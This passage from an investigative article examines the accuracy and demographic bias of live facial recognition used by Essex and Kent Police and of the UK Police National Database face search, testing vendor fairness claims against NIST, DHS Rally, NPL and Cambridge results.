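| White men | 0.0010 | 1,000 comparisons | 86% |
| Black men | 0.0007 | 1,429 comparisons | 75% |
| White women | 0.0005 | 2,000 comparisons | 63% |
| Black women | 0.0011 | 909 comparisons | 89% |

Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, 0.0011 − 0.0005 = 0.0006. He describes this as a gap of 6 in 10,000 comparisons between the two groups and says that the closer it is to zero, the more evenly the system treats people.

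Dividing the rates instead gives 0.0011 / 0.0005 = 2.2, so in any one comparison with a stranger, the software is 2.2 times as likely to make a false match for a Black woman as for a white woman. That is a modest ratio for face recognition, and a force could reasonably have accepted it. Subtraction hides the ratio because the difference between two small numbers is always small. If a stricter threshold cut all four rates by a factor of 100, the differential would fall to 0.000006, which would look like a hundredfold gain in fairness, but Black women would still get 2.2 times as many false matches as white women.

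Six in 10,000 is also less rare than it sounds, because each person who walks past the van goes through 2,000 comparisons. At these rates, if the watchlist held only people of her own group, a Black woman would match an average of 2.2 wrong people on it, and a white woman would match one.

That is why the last column of the table looks absurd. An FMR of one in 1,000 may do for checking one face against one passport, but with 2,000 people on the list and independent comparisons,

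1 − (1 − 0.001)^2,000 ≈ 0.86

so the system would falsely flag about 86% of white men who walked past. The real share would be lower on a mixed watchlist, since strangers of different sexes or origins seldom match, but it would still be far too high for officers to act on. Essex plainly doesn't run its system like this, as it counted four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. The four rates therefore describe a much looser threshold than the one on the van, and the gap between groups at the stricter threshold could be larger or smaller.

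Computer Weekly confirmed with NIST that the FMR in the assessment comes from one-to-one verification. Corsight did not tell the reporter whether its search works as a series of one-to-one comparisons, or whether it adjusts the scores to limit false positives. If it adjusts them, neither the 86% nor the four rates apply.

Jennings also writes that NIST sets the baseline of 0.0010 on the group that tends to do best, usually white men. But in his own figures, white women and Black men have lower rates than white men. His list has only four groups, which leaves out people of South Asian or East Asian origin, and it doesn't show how the rates change with age.

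### How NIST compares groups

Corsight had been advertising its fairness for two years by the time Essex bought from it. In July 2022 Corsight AI (2022) announced that it had ranked top in NIST's latest bias testing and that its false match rates for Black men and women were "now identical" to those for white men and women. Five days later *Corsight sets bias benchmark in new NIST evaluation* (Weiss, 2022) repeated this in the trade press and called the company the gold standard for bias. But the figures in the Essex assessment, which Jennings dates to the same month, put the rate for Black women at more than twice that for white women, and the rate for Black men below that for white men. Tony Porter, the company's chief privacy officer and a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, did say at the time that it did not regard bias as solved.

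In September 2022 a second vendor, IDEMIA, also claimed this distinction, saying its algorithm was the fairest among the 100 most accurate in NIST's one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Both companies could find a basis for the claim because there are many ways to measure fairness between groups.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several measures of how the false match rate (FMR) differs between groups. NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, about one in 33,000, then calculates the rate for every combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. The main summary measure is the highest rate divided by the lowest. Others divide the highest rate by an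 average, or measure how widely the rates spread around it. None simply subtracts one group's rate from another's. The closest is the Gini coefficient, which averages the differences between groups but then divides by the mean, so that a strict threshold doesn't make an algorithm look fair.

Computer Weekly found that Corsight ranked 22nd on NIST's ratio, with a score of 113. IDEMIA ranked first with a ratio of 5. Corsight's algorithm produced the most false matches for older West African women.

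Only some of the reasons for the difference between 2.2 and 113 reflect badly on Corsight's algorithm. NIST compared 50 groups instead of four, so the highest and lowest rates were bound to be further apart. It also used a stricter threshold, and it separated West Africans from East Africans and the old from the young. The ratio can also penalise an algorithm for doing exceptionally well for one group. Twenty-second place in a table with hundreds of entries is respectable. It doesn't disprove a claim about July 2022 either, since NIST last updated the table in March 2025 and some of the algorithms above Corsight's may be newer. Still, a force reading the table would have learnt that false match rates differed a hundredfold between some groups, which the "0.0006" figure doesn't show.

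Subtracting error rates can be very misleading. A hypothetical algorithm might wrongly match the worst-off group in 0.0003 of comparisons and the best-off group in about 0.0000027, which is 113 times less often. The difference, or "bias differential", would be about 0.0003, half the figure in the Essex assessment. By that measure, the algorithm would be twice as fair as one whose worst ratio was 2.2.

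Like the four rates, NIST's ratio comes from one-to-one comparisons, so it applies only to searches built from them. Even NIST's stricter threshold is much too loose for street use, because at an FMR of 0.00003, a watchlist of 2,000 would falsely flag about 6% of passers-by.

### A threshold from another company's software

Under the earlier version of the assessment, the force would also set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", the level at which false positives were equitable across all groups. That finding came from NPL's tests of NeoFace, the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. A score of 0.6 from NEC's software is not equivalent to a 0.6 from Corsight's, any more than the two John Lennon scores that Grother compared were equivalent. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, told Computer Weekly that the assessment was "clearly inadequate" and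 came from a cut-and-paste exercise with largely irrelevant material.

Jennings says the force has used a threshold of 0.55 at every deployment, not the borrowed 0.6, so for a time the assessment specified a stricter setting than the one on the van. In his 2026 version, he drops the 0.6 and notes that a threshold applies to only one piece of software. By then NPL had tested Corsight's software too, and he could cite results at 0.55.

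The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a version of Corsight's software called Apollo 4, while the NIST figures are for Corsight_003, which the company submitted in mid-2022. Jennings doesn't explain how the two are related. Most developers submit new software to NIST every year or two, and Corsight gave Computer Weekly no reason for stopping. The newer software may well be better, but retraining a network can change error rates differently for each group, so a buyer can't assume that a fairness result carries over even if overall accuracy improves.

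### The Rally and the "#1" claim

The second American result came from the 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, the DHS test in Maryland that paired ten matching algorithms with four camera systems. Two other camera makers dropped out, one before installation and one during it. Each camera system had to fit into a six-by-eight-foot space and photograph people as they walked through a mock checkpoint, while people who had opted out passed on either side. DHS published the results under aliases, and Corsight's was "Tioga".

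Jennings reports that Corsight's algorithm was "top ranked" for accuracy and lack of bias, with an overall rate of 99.8%. This matching rate measures how well the algorithm did with the pictures it received and excludes people the camera failed to photograph properly. The best pairing of camera and algorithm failed to identify 26 travellers in 1,000, and an algorithm with a 99.8% matching rate would account for only about two of those failures.

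Several vendors had the same 99.8% result. Paravision (2023) reported it on three of the four cameras, along with a "#1 overall ranking across all test scenarios". Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* records the same rate for NEC and Vision-Box, and a tie for the top results for Corsight. The Brazilian vendor Griaule also announced 99.8% and described its performance as "winning". With 575 volunteers, 99.8% means the algorithm missed about one person. The volunteers included a set of twins, so the leading systems may all have failed on the same faces. The camera maker Thales said its single-camera system reached 97.4% in groups of four with any of the four best algorithms. A buyer could not have used the Rally to choose among those four.

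Corsight nevertheless told customers that "no matter how you look at it, Corsight is ranked #1", and also claimed first place for dark skin, Asian people and women. When IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, asked DHS about this in August 2023, DHS replied, "We do not know what this claim, being '#1' is referring to." It added that the rules required companies to clear their claims with DHS first, so as not to misrepresent their results. Essex Police began its procurement months later, and the 2026 assessment still describes the algorithm as top ranked.

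The claim of first place had some basis, because the result was a tie for first, but it left out the others in the tie.

The bigger problem for a police force is that the Rally measured how often systems recognised people they were supposed to recognise. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out that it did not compare false positives across groups. When a system misses someone on the watchlist, that person walks on, but a false positive may lead an officer to stop a passer-by. The Rally did check whether systems picked up people who had opted out, but that tests privacy and where the camera points. An algorithm could score 99.8% in the Rally and still produce many more false alerts for Black women than for white men.

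Even on missed people, the figure that Essex quoted leaves out the Rally's main finding about skin tone. Jennings cites matching rates above 99.3% for every skin tone group on all four cameras, but the results were worse when the cameras' own performance was included. Across all 40 combinations, people with darker skin were identified 91.4% of the time in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. Only nine combinations reached 95% for all skin tones, as Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reported. Most of the difference arose when the cameras took the pictures, so the force had scores for the part of the system that caused little of the gap. The Rally also could not show how the cameras on the force's vans would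 photograph dark skin on a high street.

Arun Vemury, who directs the centre that ran the Rally, told a NIST conference that staged tests can compare races and skin tones, which tests in real use cannot (Vemury 2022, *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*). The equivalent for live facial recognition is a staged test of the Essex vans with volunteers of known ethnicity. Cambridge University ran one with 188 actors in February 2025, about six months after the first deployment.

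### What the force and the supplier answered

In its defence, Essex Police told Computer Weekly in 2025 that it took its equality duty very seriously and that its contract required the supplier to make sure the software had been tested enough to meet the tender specification. The force can hold the supplier to that clause if the software falls short. But the clause doesn't fulfil the equality duty, which a public body can't hand to a contractor, and it leaves the choice of tests to the company with the most to gain from a good result.

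The other defence is stronger. Jennings writes that live facial recognition has no nationally agreed standard and, until very recently, had no approved or mandatory testing, so each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get independent results from its supplier. The two forces that used NEC's software could rely on NPL's tests of it, but a force that chose another vendor could not. If forces had to commission a laboratory study before every purchase, most would buy whatever the Metropolitan Police had bought.

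But the force could have made some enquiries at almost no cost. NIST's table of differences between demographic groups is free to read, and Grother, who runs the tests, answered a journalist's questions about how one-to-one rates relate to searches. The force could also have asked Corsight for one-to-many results at a strict threshold, or for the version number of the software on offer. Between July 2023 and July 2024 it consulted its ethics and advisory groups several times. Their recorded feedback covers uses of the system, openness with the public, police resources, masks and where the data came from, but not false matches in different ethnic groups.

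The force also said in 2025 that it was working with Cambridge University on testing and that NPL had agreed to test the software that summer. The force did not tell Computer Weekly why its assessment relied on tests of another company's algorithm, or why it had not commissioned its own tests before the first deployment. Corsight called the facts put to it "partial, manipulated and misleading", and said that NIST and others had proven its algorithms to be the least biased in the industry for gender and ethnicity. When Computer Weekly asked which facts were wrong, the company did not identify any.

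The force paused its deployments in August 2025 after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. After the pause became public, Big Brother Watch said the force appeared to have taken the company's claims "at face value" and deployed a system it had not tested. That criticism is a little harsh given the two days in July 2024, but fair about the 0.0006 figure. Even in the 2026 version, Jennings lists the four rates, subtracts one from another and states as fact that this was the lowest differential of any algorithm submitted to NIST, dropping the earlier qualifier "according to the supplier".

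His list of evidence has also gained items that don't help a reader judge the software. It includes Corsight's certificate under ISO 42001, a standard that covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't measure error rates. The standards for a further set of tests include one on modelling medical images for 3D printing.

### Kent adopts the same assessment

In June 2026 the neighbouring force, Kent Police, prepared to adopt the Essex system. Aaron Watkin, a Kent detective inspector, sets out the plan to take over the Essex model, policy, procedures and testing evidence in *Equality impact assessment* (Watkin, 2026). Jennings acts as authorising officer for both forces. Sharing makes some sense because the supplier and software are the same, and a second round of laboratory tests would mostly waste money.

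But Watkin repeats the 2022 evidence unchanged, including the four false match rates, the subtraction, the claim that the differential is the lowest of any algorithm, and the "top-ranked" result under the name Tioga. Kent therefore relies on results for a four-year-old version of the software, although Computer Weekly had publicly questioned those results a year earlier.

Watkin leaves out the newer evidence. He lists NPL's tests as "ongoing" and the Cambridge study as an interim report, although the reports on both had come out on March 13, three months earlier. He credits Essex with 52 deployments and one false alert, while Jennings gives 76 deployments and four false alerts, and he doesn't mention the pause. His totals closely match the figures Essex Police gave the press in May 2025, so he seems to have started from a text about a year old.

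Local consultation is also thin. For most of the Kent committees, the date is "TBC" and the box beside it contains feedback that Essex received. In one box, the Essex ethics committee's view that live facial recognition in Essex was in the public interest has been reworded to refer to Kent. Watkin labels the entry as an Essex update, and someone may still fill in the dates. Until then, Kent has no local view on record from the committees it plans to consult, and under *Bridges* it must meet its duty itself.

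Watkin writes that "one algorithm is not the same as the next" and that any threshold is specific to its software. But for age and ethnicity, he relies on an NPL finding that error rates were equitable at a threshold of 0.6. This must be the old finding about NEC's software, because he lists NPL's tests of Corsight's software as unfinished.

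## The same supplier's system tested on the street

The finding about a threshold of 0.6 that Watkin borrowed comes from NPL's test of NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. The results are in Mansfield (2023), *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*.

In July and August 2022, volunteers walked among the crowd past the cameras at five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. The police left them off the day's watchlist because alerts for them would have interrupted the operation. That autumn, NPL replayed the video through NeoFace, using a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody pictures. NPL knew which volunteers had walked past and when, so it could count misses as well as false alerts.

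At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes. NPL scaled the false alerts to realistic watchlists and expected the software to wrongly flag one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, or one in 60,000 with 1,000 images. An older version of NeoFace had recognised 72% and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. On still photographs of the same volunteers, the software ranked the right person first every time, so the 11% it missed on the street probably had more to do with the video, the crowd and the threshold than with difficulty telling these people apart.

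The recognition rate ranged from 83% to 94% across deployments and from 83% to 93% across demographic groups. The under-20s had the lowest rate, but all the under-18s had come on the busiest day, when other people blocked the camera's view of shorter volunteers. Mansfield attributes the lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding.

The older rate of one in 1,000 had already caused a public argument. The Met gave the error rate in its early trials as 0.1%. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex independently reviewed those trials in *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*. Their figures gave an error rate of 81%. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*. Verdict explained that the rates differed because the Met had divided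 the wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while the 81% came from dividing them by the matches reported.

Both calculations can be right. Suppose 10,000 people walk past, two of them are on the watchlist, and the software spots both. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, it also flags about ten strangers, so the error rate is 0.1% per face and 83% per alert. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a wrongful stop needs the per-face rate. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the per-alert rate, which also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. The 81% also counts every match that the reviewers could not confirm as a mistake, so it may overstate the software's error rate.

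### Corsight's software on the same footage

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) replayed the 2022 video through Corsight's software and published the results in March 2026 as *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*. The 401 volunteers were aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. They were asked to make ten walks each, which gave 3,988 passes over the five days. NPL ran the video once with their photographs on the watchlist, to count misses, and once without them, so that any alert for a volunteer was false.

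| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts, 180,000 images | Expected FPIR, 18,000 images | Expected FPIR, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 and watchlists of about 2,000, so the last column roughly matches its settings. But the figure of one in 57,000 is based on only seven false alerts, all caused by three volunteers. The averages for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on half of her ten walks. Without her, the result would have been about one in 200,000.

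NPL judged the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only three people involved, the test could hardly have found a significant difference in false alerts. At a threshold of 40 there were enough alerts to compare, and against the full watchlist the software wrongly flagged Black women on 10.2% of their passes and white women on 0.24%. On a list of 1,800, the rate for Black women would be about one in 1,000, the upper limit suggested by the College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to forces in England and Wales. The gap may well persist at 55, but the rates at that threshold are so low that it would affect few people.

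Buyers can also learn little about one vendor's fairness from another's results. On the same footage, NeoFace recognised Asian women most often and Black women least often, while Corsight's software did best on Black men (94%) and worst on white men (86%). The differences were not statistically significant for either system.

Corsight's results varied slightly more between days and places, from 84% on Oxford Street on July 7 to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on July 28, a significant difference. More Black volunteers came on July 28 than on the other days, so the higher rate at Piccadilly Circus may explain some of the apparent advantage for Black men.

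All five days were bright and sunny, so the replay can't show how the system performs at dusk, in rain, or in winter, when people wear hoods and scarves. The video came from cameras that other forces had set up for other software, not from the Essex vans. NPL told the volunteers not to look down at their phones, though many passers-by do.

The watchlist photographs were also better than the police usually have. NPL took them on the same day as the walks, with the volunteers facing the camera in even light against a grey background. Jennings notes that the Essex watchlists use pictures from police records, some of which may be several years old, and pictures of missing people supplied by their families. NPL classes its test as a technology evaluation. Its 89% is a better guide to the street than the 99.8% from the DHS Rally because it counts every pass by a volunteer, but the software still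 had good video and nearly ideal photographs.

### Chelmsford, February 2025

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University tested the vans in February 2025 by having 188 actors walk past the force's cameras during a live deployment in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people it should have recognised (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). False alerts were extremely rare.

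The system was also 27% more likely to identify Black participants than everyone else, and 31% more likely to identify them than white participants, according to *Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial* (2026). Jennings describes the gap as ten more people in every hundred. About a quarter of the actors were Black and half of all the actors were identified, so if the percentages are plain ratios of identification rates, the system identified roughly 60% of Black participants and 46% of white participants, a gap of about 14 in every hundred. It also identified men more often than women.

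A correct alert does not wrong an innocent person, and Essex Police stresses that false identification has been the main national concern. But a system that finds Black suspects more reliably than white ones will lead to more arrests of Black people, even if equal numbers of wanted Black and white people walk past. Bland told the two reporters that this warranted further investigation.

The two studies disagree less about ethnicity than the force's public statements suggest. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes a spokesperson who said that the first study indicated a potential bias and the second found none that was statistically relevant. Both studies found that the software recognised Black men best. In NPL's results, the gap between Black and white volunteers was 3.2 percentage points at thresholds of both 55 and 40, but it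 was statistically significant only at 40. A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the gap in Chelmsford was several times larger.

The false alerts need more care than Essex Police has given them. Six people in the Cambridge study were misidentified, and four of them were Black. If misidentifications were random, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time, and Bland and Verrey called the result "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Jennings nevertheless lists no disparity in incorrect identification among the findings at a threshold of 55, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says neither study found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. Six is a small number, and some of the six may have come from thresholds below 55, but NPL found the same pattern at 40.

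### 89% or 51%

The studies settle very little about why one found 89% and the other about half.

Both tests used a threshold of 55, so a different setting doesn't explain the different results, unless the software had changed between the tests and the same score no longer meant the same thing. NPL identifies the version it tested as Apollo 4. Jennings refers to what Cambridge tested only as the Corsight software, and Wilding and Booth call it the same technology, so it is unclear which version Cambridge tested.

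Light and location probably matter, since Essex Police says both studies found that the surroundings affect how well the system identifies people. But the five sunny deployments in NPL's test differed by only nine points, and conditions on a February day in Chelmsford would have to account for almost 40. The cameras are also a plausible cause. Essex Police has since added wide lenses and increased how large a face must appear on camera before the software tries to match it. Separating the effect of the cameras from that of the weather would require filming the same people with both sets of cameras, which neither study did.

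The force's ethics advisers, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), told it not to ignore either study and suggested meeting NPL and Cambridge together to find out why the results differed. In its May 2026 account of the two studies, Essex Police reports that the algorithm "performs at a high level" and does not mention that one study found that the algorithm missed half the people on the list.

The Cambridge figure deserves more weight for a force that wants to know how well face recognition will work from its own vans, because it was measured with those vans on an Essex street in winter. NPL's figure is better for comparing Corsight's software with NEC's, since both processed the same video.

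### What the deployment figures count

By February 2026 Jennings had counted 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones. That is one false alert for every 650,000 faces and about one for every 90 alerts. Both rates are far better than in the Met's early trials. The national guideline is loose by comparison. It allows one false alert per 1,000 faces, so the force could have wrongly flagged 2,586 people, about seven for every correct alert, and still met it.

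At NPL's rate of one in 57,000, that many faces would produce about 45 false alerts. The force may have done better than the test, but there are several reasons to doubt that the two counts measure the same thing.

It isn't clear how many people the 2.6 million faces represent. Corsight's software logs "appearances", and one person can be logged several times by passing behind someone else or moving from one camera's view to another's. NPL merged these repeats into a single pass. The force's totals are also hard to reconcile. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported 383,356 match attempts in the first 38 deployments, about 10,000 each. The next 38 would have had to average 58,000 to reach 2.6 million. Essex Police's web page lists the same 76 deployments and four false alerts but only 108,000 faces. At NPL's rate, that many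 faces would produce two false alerts. Essex Police also puts the chance of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000. But 0.2% is one in 500, which is close to NPL's rate for a watchlist of 180,000 images, about 90 times the size of the force's.

The people also differ. NPL's watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and of men and women. At thresholds of 50 and above, none of NPL's white volunteers set off a false alert, so if most people on an Essex high street are white, the system should produce fewer false alerts there. Nobody can work out how many fewer, because the force doesn't record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

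Finally, the force itself decides which alerts were false, based on whether the operator in the van, or an officer who speaks to the person, concludes that it is the wrong person. The force's page lists 16 deployments since it returned to the street in 2026. All 145 alerts are recorded as positive, but officers intervened in only 118 cases. In the other 27, an operator presumably decided by comparing two pictures. The 2019 reviewers counted only confirmed matches as correct, so they would not have counted those 27 as correct.

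### Why the police can't count the people they miss

Essex Police defines its true recognition rate as the number of times people on the watchlist trigger a correct alert, divided by the number of times they pass the cameras. The police know the first number but not the second, since a miss triggers no alert.

On October 19, 2024, the force scanned 39,401 faces in Southend against a watchlist of 1,322 people and got five alerts, one of which led officers to the wrong person. To find out why, it reran the footage at the police station with the threshold at 40, and the software flagged the same five people and four more. Jennings concludes that the original threshold had caused the system to miss four people on the watchlist, although he says the visual comparison was "not conclusive".

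If he is right, at least eight wanted people walked past that day and the system caught four of them, which is close to the Cambridge result. But lowering the threshold to 40 also produces more false matches. At the rate NPL measured at that setting, 39,401 faces and a list of 1,322 would produce about eight false alerts, so all four extra matches could have been shoppers who looked a little like someone on the list. Even if all four were genuine, the rerun would have missed anybody who scored below 40 or whose face the cameras never caught.

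The force keeps its footage for up to 31 days but deletes each watchlist within 24 hours, unless it retains data for an evaluation, so a rerun like the one in 2024 now has to be planned in advance. A test with volunteers walking past the van would give a clearer answer.

Whether 55 is the right threshold also depends on how many people the system misses. Bland and Verrey thought the force could safely lower it, but Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against it. Using NPL's results, he told the force that a threshold of 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to the false alert rate. The 0.23% must be for the watchlist of 180,000, since NPL expected a rate of only 0.012% for a list of 1,800 even at a threshold of 45. For a list of 2,000, the increase would be about one false alert in 39,000 faces.

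Taylor's conclusion still holds after this correction if NPL's figures describe how the vans perform. Over 2.6 million faces, the lower threshold would then have added about 66 false alerts and found about seven more wanted people. If the vans instead miss half the people on the list, as Cambridge found, a lower threshold might find many more than seven. The recorded false alerts also suggest that it would add well under 66 false alerts. But any extra false alerts would fall mostly on Black women if NPL's results at low thresholds hold in Essex.

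### Four false alerts and the pictures behind them

The force investigated each of its four false alerts. In the October 19, 2024 case, somebody had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original picture. Corsight then changed the software to reject images below a certain quality. On August 18, 2025, the system accepted a file of only 1.9 kilobytes and matched it to the wrong person. Jennings says the system should have rejected the file.

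The picture used on August 23 was of reasonable quality, at 9 kilobytes. The match scored 55.19, just over the threshold, and Jennings says the two people looked very alike. Three days later the system matched a passer-by to a high-risk missing child, with a score of 75.46. The child's picture was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended size, but it showed the child in profile.

Essex Police now puts all four down to poor-quality images. Its procedure for officers (Essex Police, 2026) says the quality of the uploaded pictures caused the three August alerts, "rather than an error in the algorithm". That explanation fits the thumbnail and the 1.9-kilobyte file. It doesn't fit the lookalike well, because any face recognition system makes false matches in which two similar faces score just above the threshold. The profile picture is a poor image for the purpose, but the software accepted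 it and gave the wrong person a very high score.

The last score, 75, should worry the force most. In NPL's test no false alert scored above 61, and NPL considered the software equitable at any threshold of 61 or higher. Raising the threshold to 63 would not have stopped this false match. The weak picture was in the watchlist, which the police control, whereas better-known mistaken arrests have started with a poor probe image. NPL could not have found this problem, because all its volunteers faced the camera for their watchlist photographs.

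The force has raised the minimum width of a face in a watchlist picture to 100 pixels. This will exclude thumbnails but not large, sharp pictures of people looking sideways.

### The pause and the return

The force last used the cameras on August 26, 2025, the day of the missing-child match, and has given two reasons for stopping. Jennings says it paused to analyse the false alerts and put things right. In its May 2026 account, the force says it paused after receiving the Cambridge study, while it looked into the findings and waited for NPL's results. Both may be true, since the false alerts and the Cambridge findings arrived within months of each other.

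The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an audit it had carried out the previous November. According to Computer Weekly, the ICO told the force to "reduce the risks" of inaccuracy and bias before using the cameras again. But on data protection, it gave the force a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a high one for retrospective search. An audit of that kind checks how an organisation handles personal data and manages risk, so it can't establish how often the cameras miss people or flag the wrong ones.

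By then the force had fitted new lenses to the cameras and raised the minimum face size for matching from 50 to 60 pixels, but had kept the threshold at 55. Corsight says it has also reduced the gap in recognition between groups and is working on further improvements. Cambridge tested the system before any of these changes, so its 50.7% may no longer apply. NPL does not say whether the version it tested included Corsight's changes.

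Deployments resumed in April 2026. In May the cameras led to 38 arrests, bringing the total since August 2024 to 162, according to Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026). By late July the force had carried out 22 deployments since the restart, which scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At NPL's rate, about six false alerts would be expected. Having none is a good result, even allowing for doubts about how the force counts faces, and the stricter rules for watchlist pictures may have helped. However, one entry on the force's page lists an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alerts, without explaining it.

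The cameras were still in use in late October, with vans in Basildon and Southend, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026). Essex Police now reviews its alerts every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, as Bland and Verrey recommended. Because the reviews cover only alerts, they can't show who the system misses. The force has promised to keep testing the software, but its equality assessment gives no date for a test in which volunteers walk past the updated vans.

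## The Police National Database: who is in the gallery, and how many

The Essex vans compare passers-by with about 2,000 faces. An officer who has only a still of a suspect, from a shop camera or a doorbell, can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND), which pools records from every police force in the United Kingdom. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that face search on the database began in 2013, was upgraded in 2021, and is used for around 25,000 searches a month. The department buys the software, an algorithm from the German company Cognitec, for all the forces. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator first compares the pictures, and an investigator then has to find something else that links the person to the crime.

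In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned NPL to test the software. It published the results in December 2025, together with a test of the IDEMIA algorithm that will replace the current software.

### One set of faces, two products

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published tests of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5 in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) and of its successor in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Both tests used 3,914 still photographs of the 401 volunteers who had walked past the police cameras in 2022. These were custody-style portraits, shots from the kind of phone an officer might carry, ordinary camera photographs and selfies. NPL put one portrait of each volunteer into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody pictures from the Metropolitan Police, and searched it with the other 3,513 photographs. It then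 searched with all 3,914, leaving out the volunteer's own portrait each time, to test searches for people who were not in the gallery.

Without a threshold, the two products perform almost identically. IDEMIA's algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Cognitec's did so in 3,510 and ranked the right person second in two of the other three. A buyer who compared the products this way would not see how differently they handle searches for people who aren't in the gallery.

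The first table gives Cognitec's false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each group of volunteers. The last row gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of searches for people in the gallery that found them.

| Cognitec threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
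| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| TPIR, all volunteers | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

IDEMIA's scores run on a different scale. NPL picked thresholds that gave overall FPIRs of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%.

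| IDEMIA threshold | 3,052 | 2,343 | 2,212 | 2,010 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 12.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
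| TPIR, all volunteers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With IDEMIA's algorithm, the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between them produces no errors on these pictures. Cognitec's true and false scores overlap, so no threshold avoids both missed and false matches. At 0.9, the software returns no false matches but misses 8% of the people it should find, with miss rates of 17% for Black men and 1% for Asian men. At 0.8, it misses only 1% overall but returns a stranger in nearly a tenth of searches for Black women who aren't in the gallery.

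The error rates of IDEMIA's algorithm also differ between groups when the threshold is outside the safe range. At the loosest setting in the table, Black women get twice as many false matches as white men. At a very strict threshold of 8,640, the algorithm finds 97.2% of Asian men and 82.0% of Black women.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Cognitec's software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women "at certain settings". That ratio comes from the 0.8 setting, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. Only about 800 of the searches used pictures of white women, so 0.1% is a single false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.7 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The bias is real, since NPL found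 the difference between white volunteers and the others highly significant at 0.8, but how much harm it does depends on the setting the police use.

### The police choose the threshold

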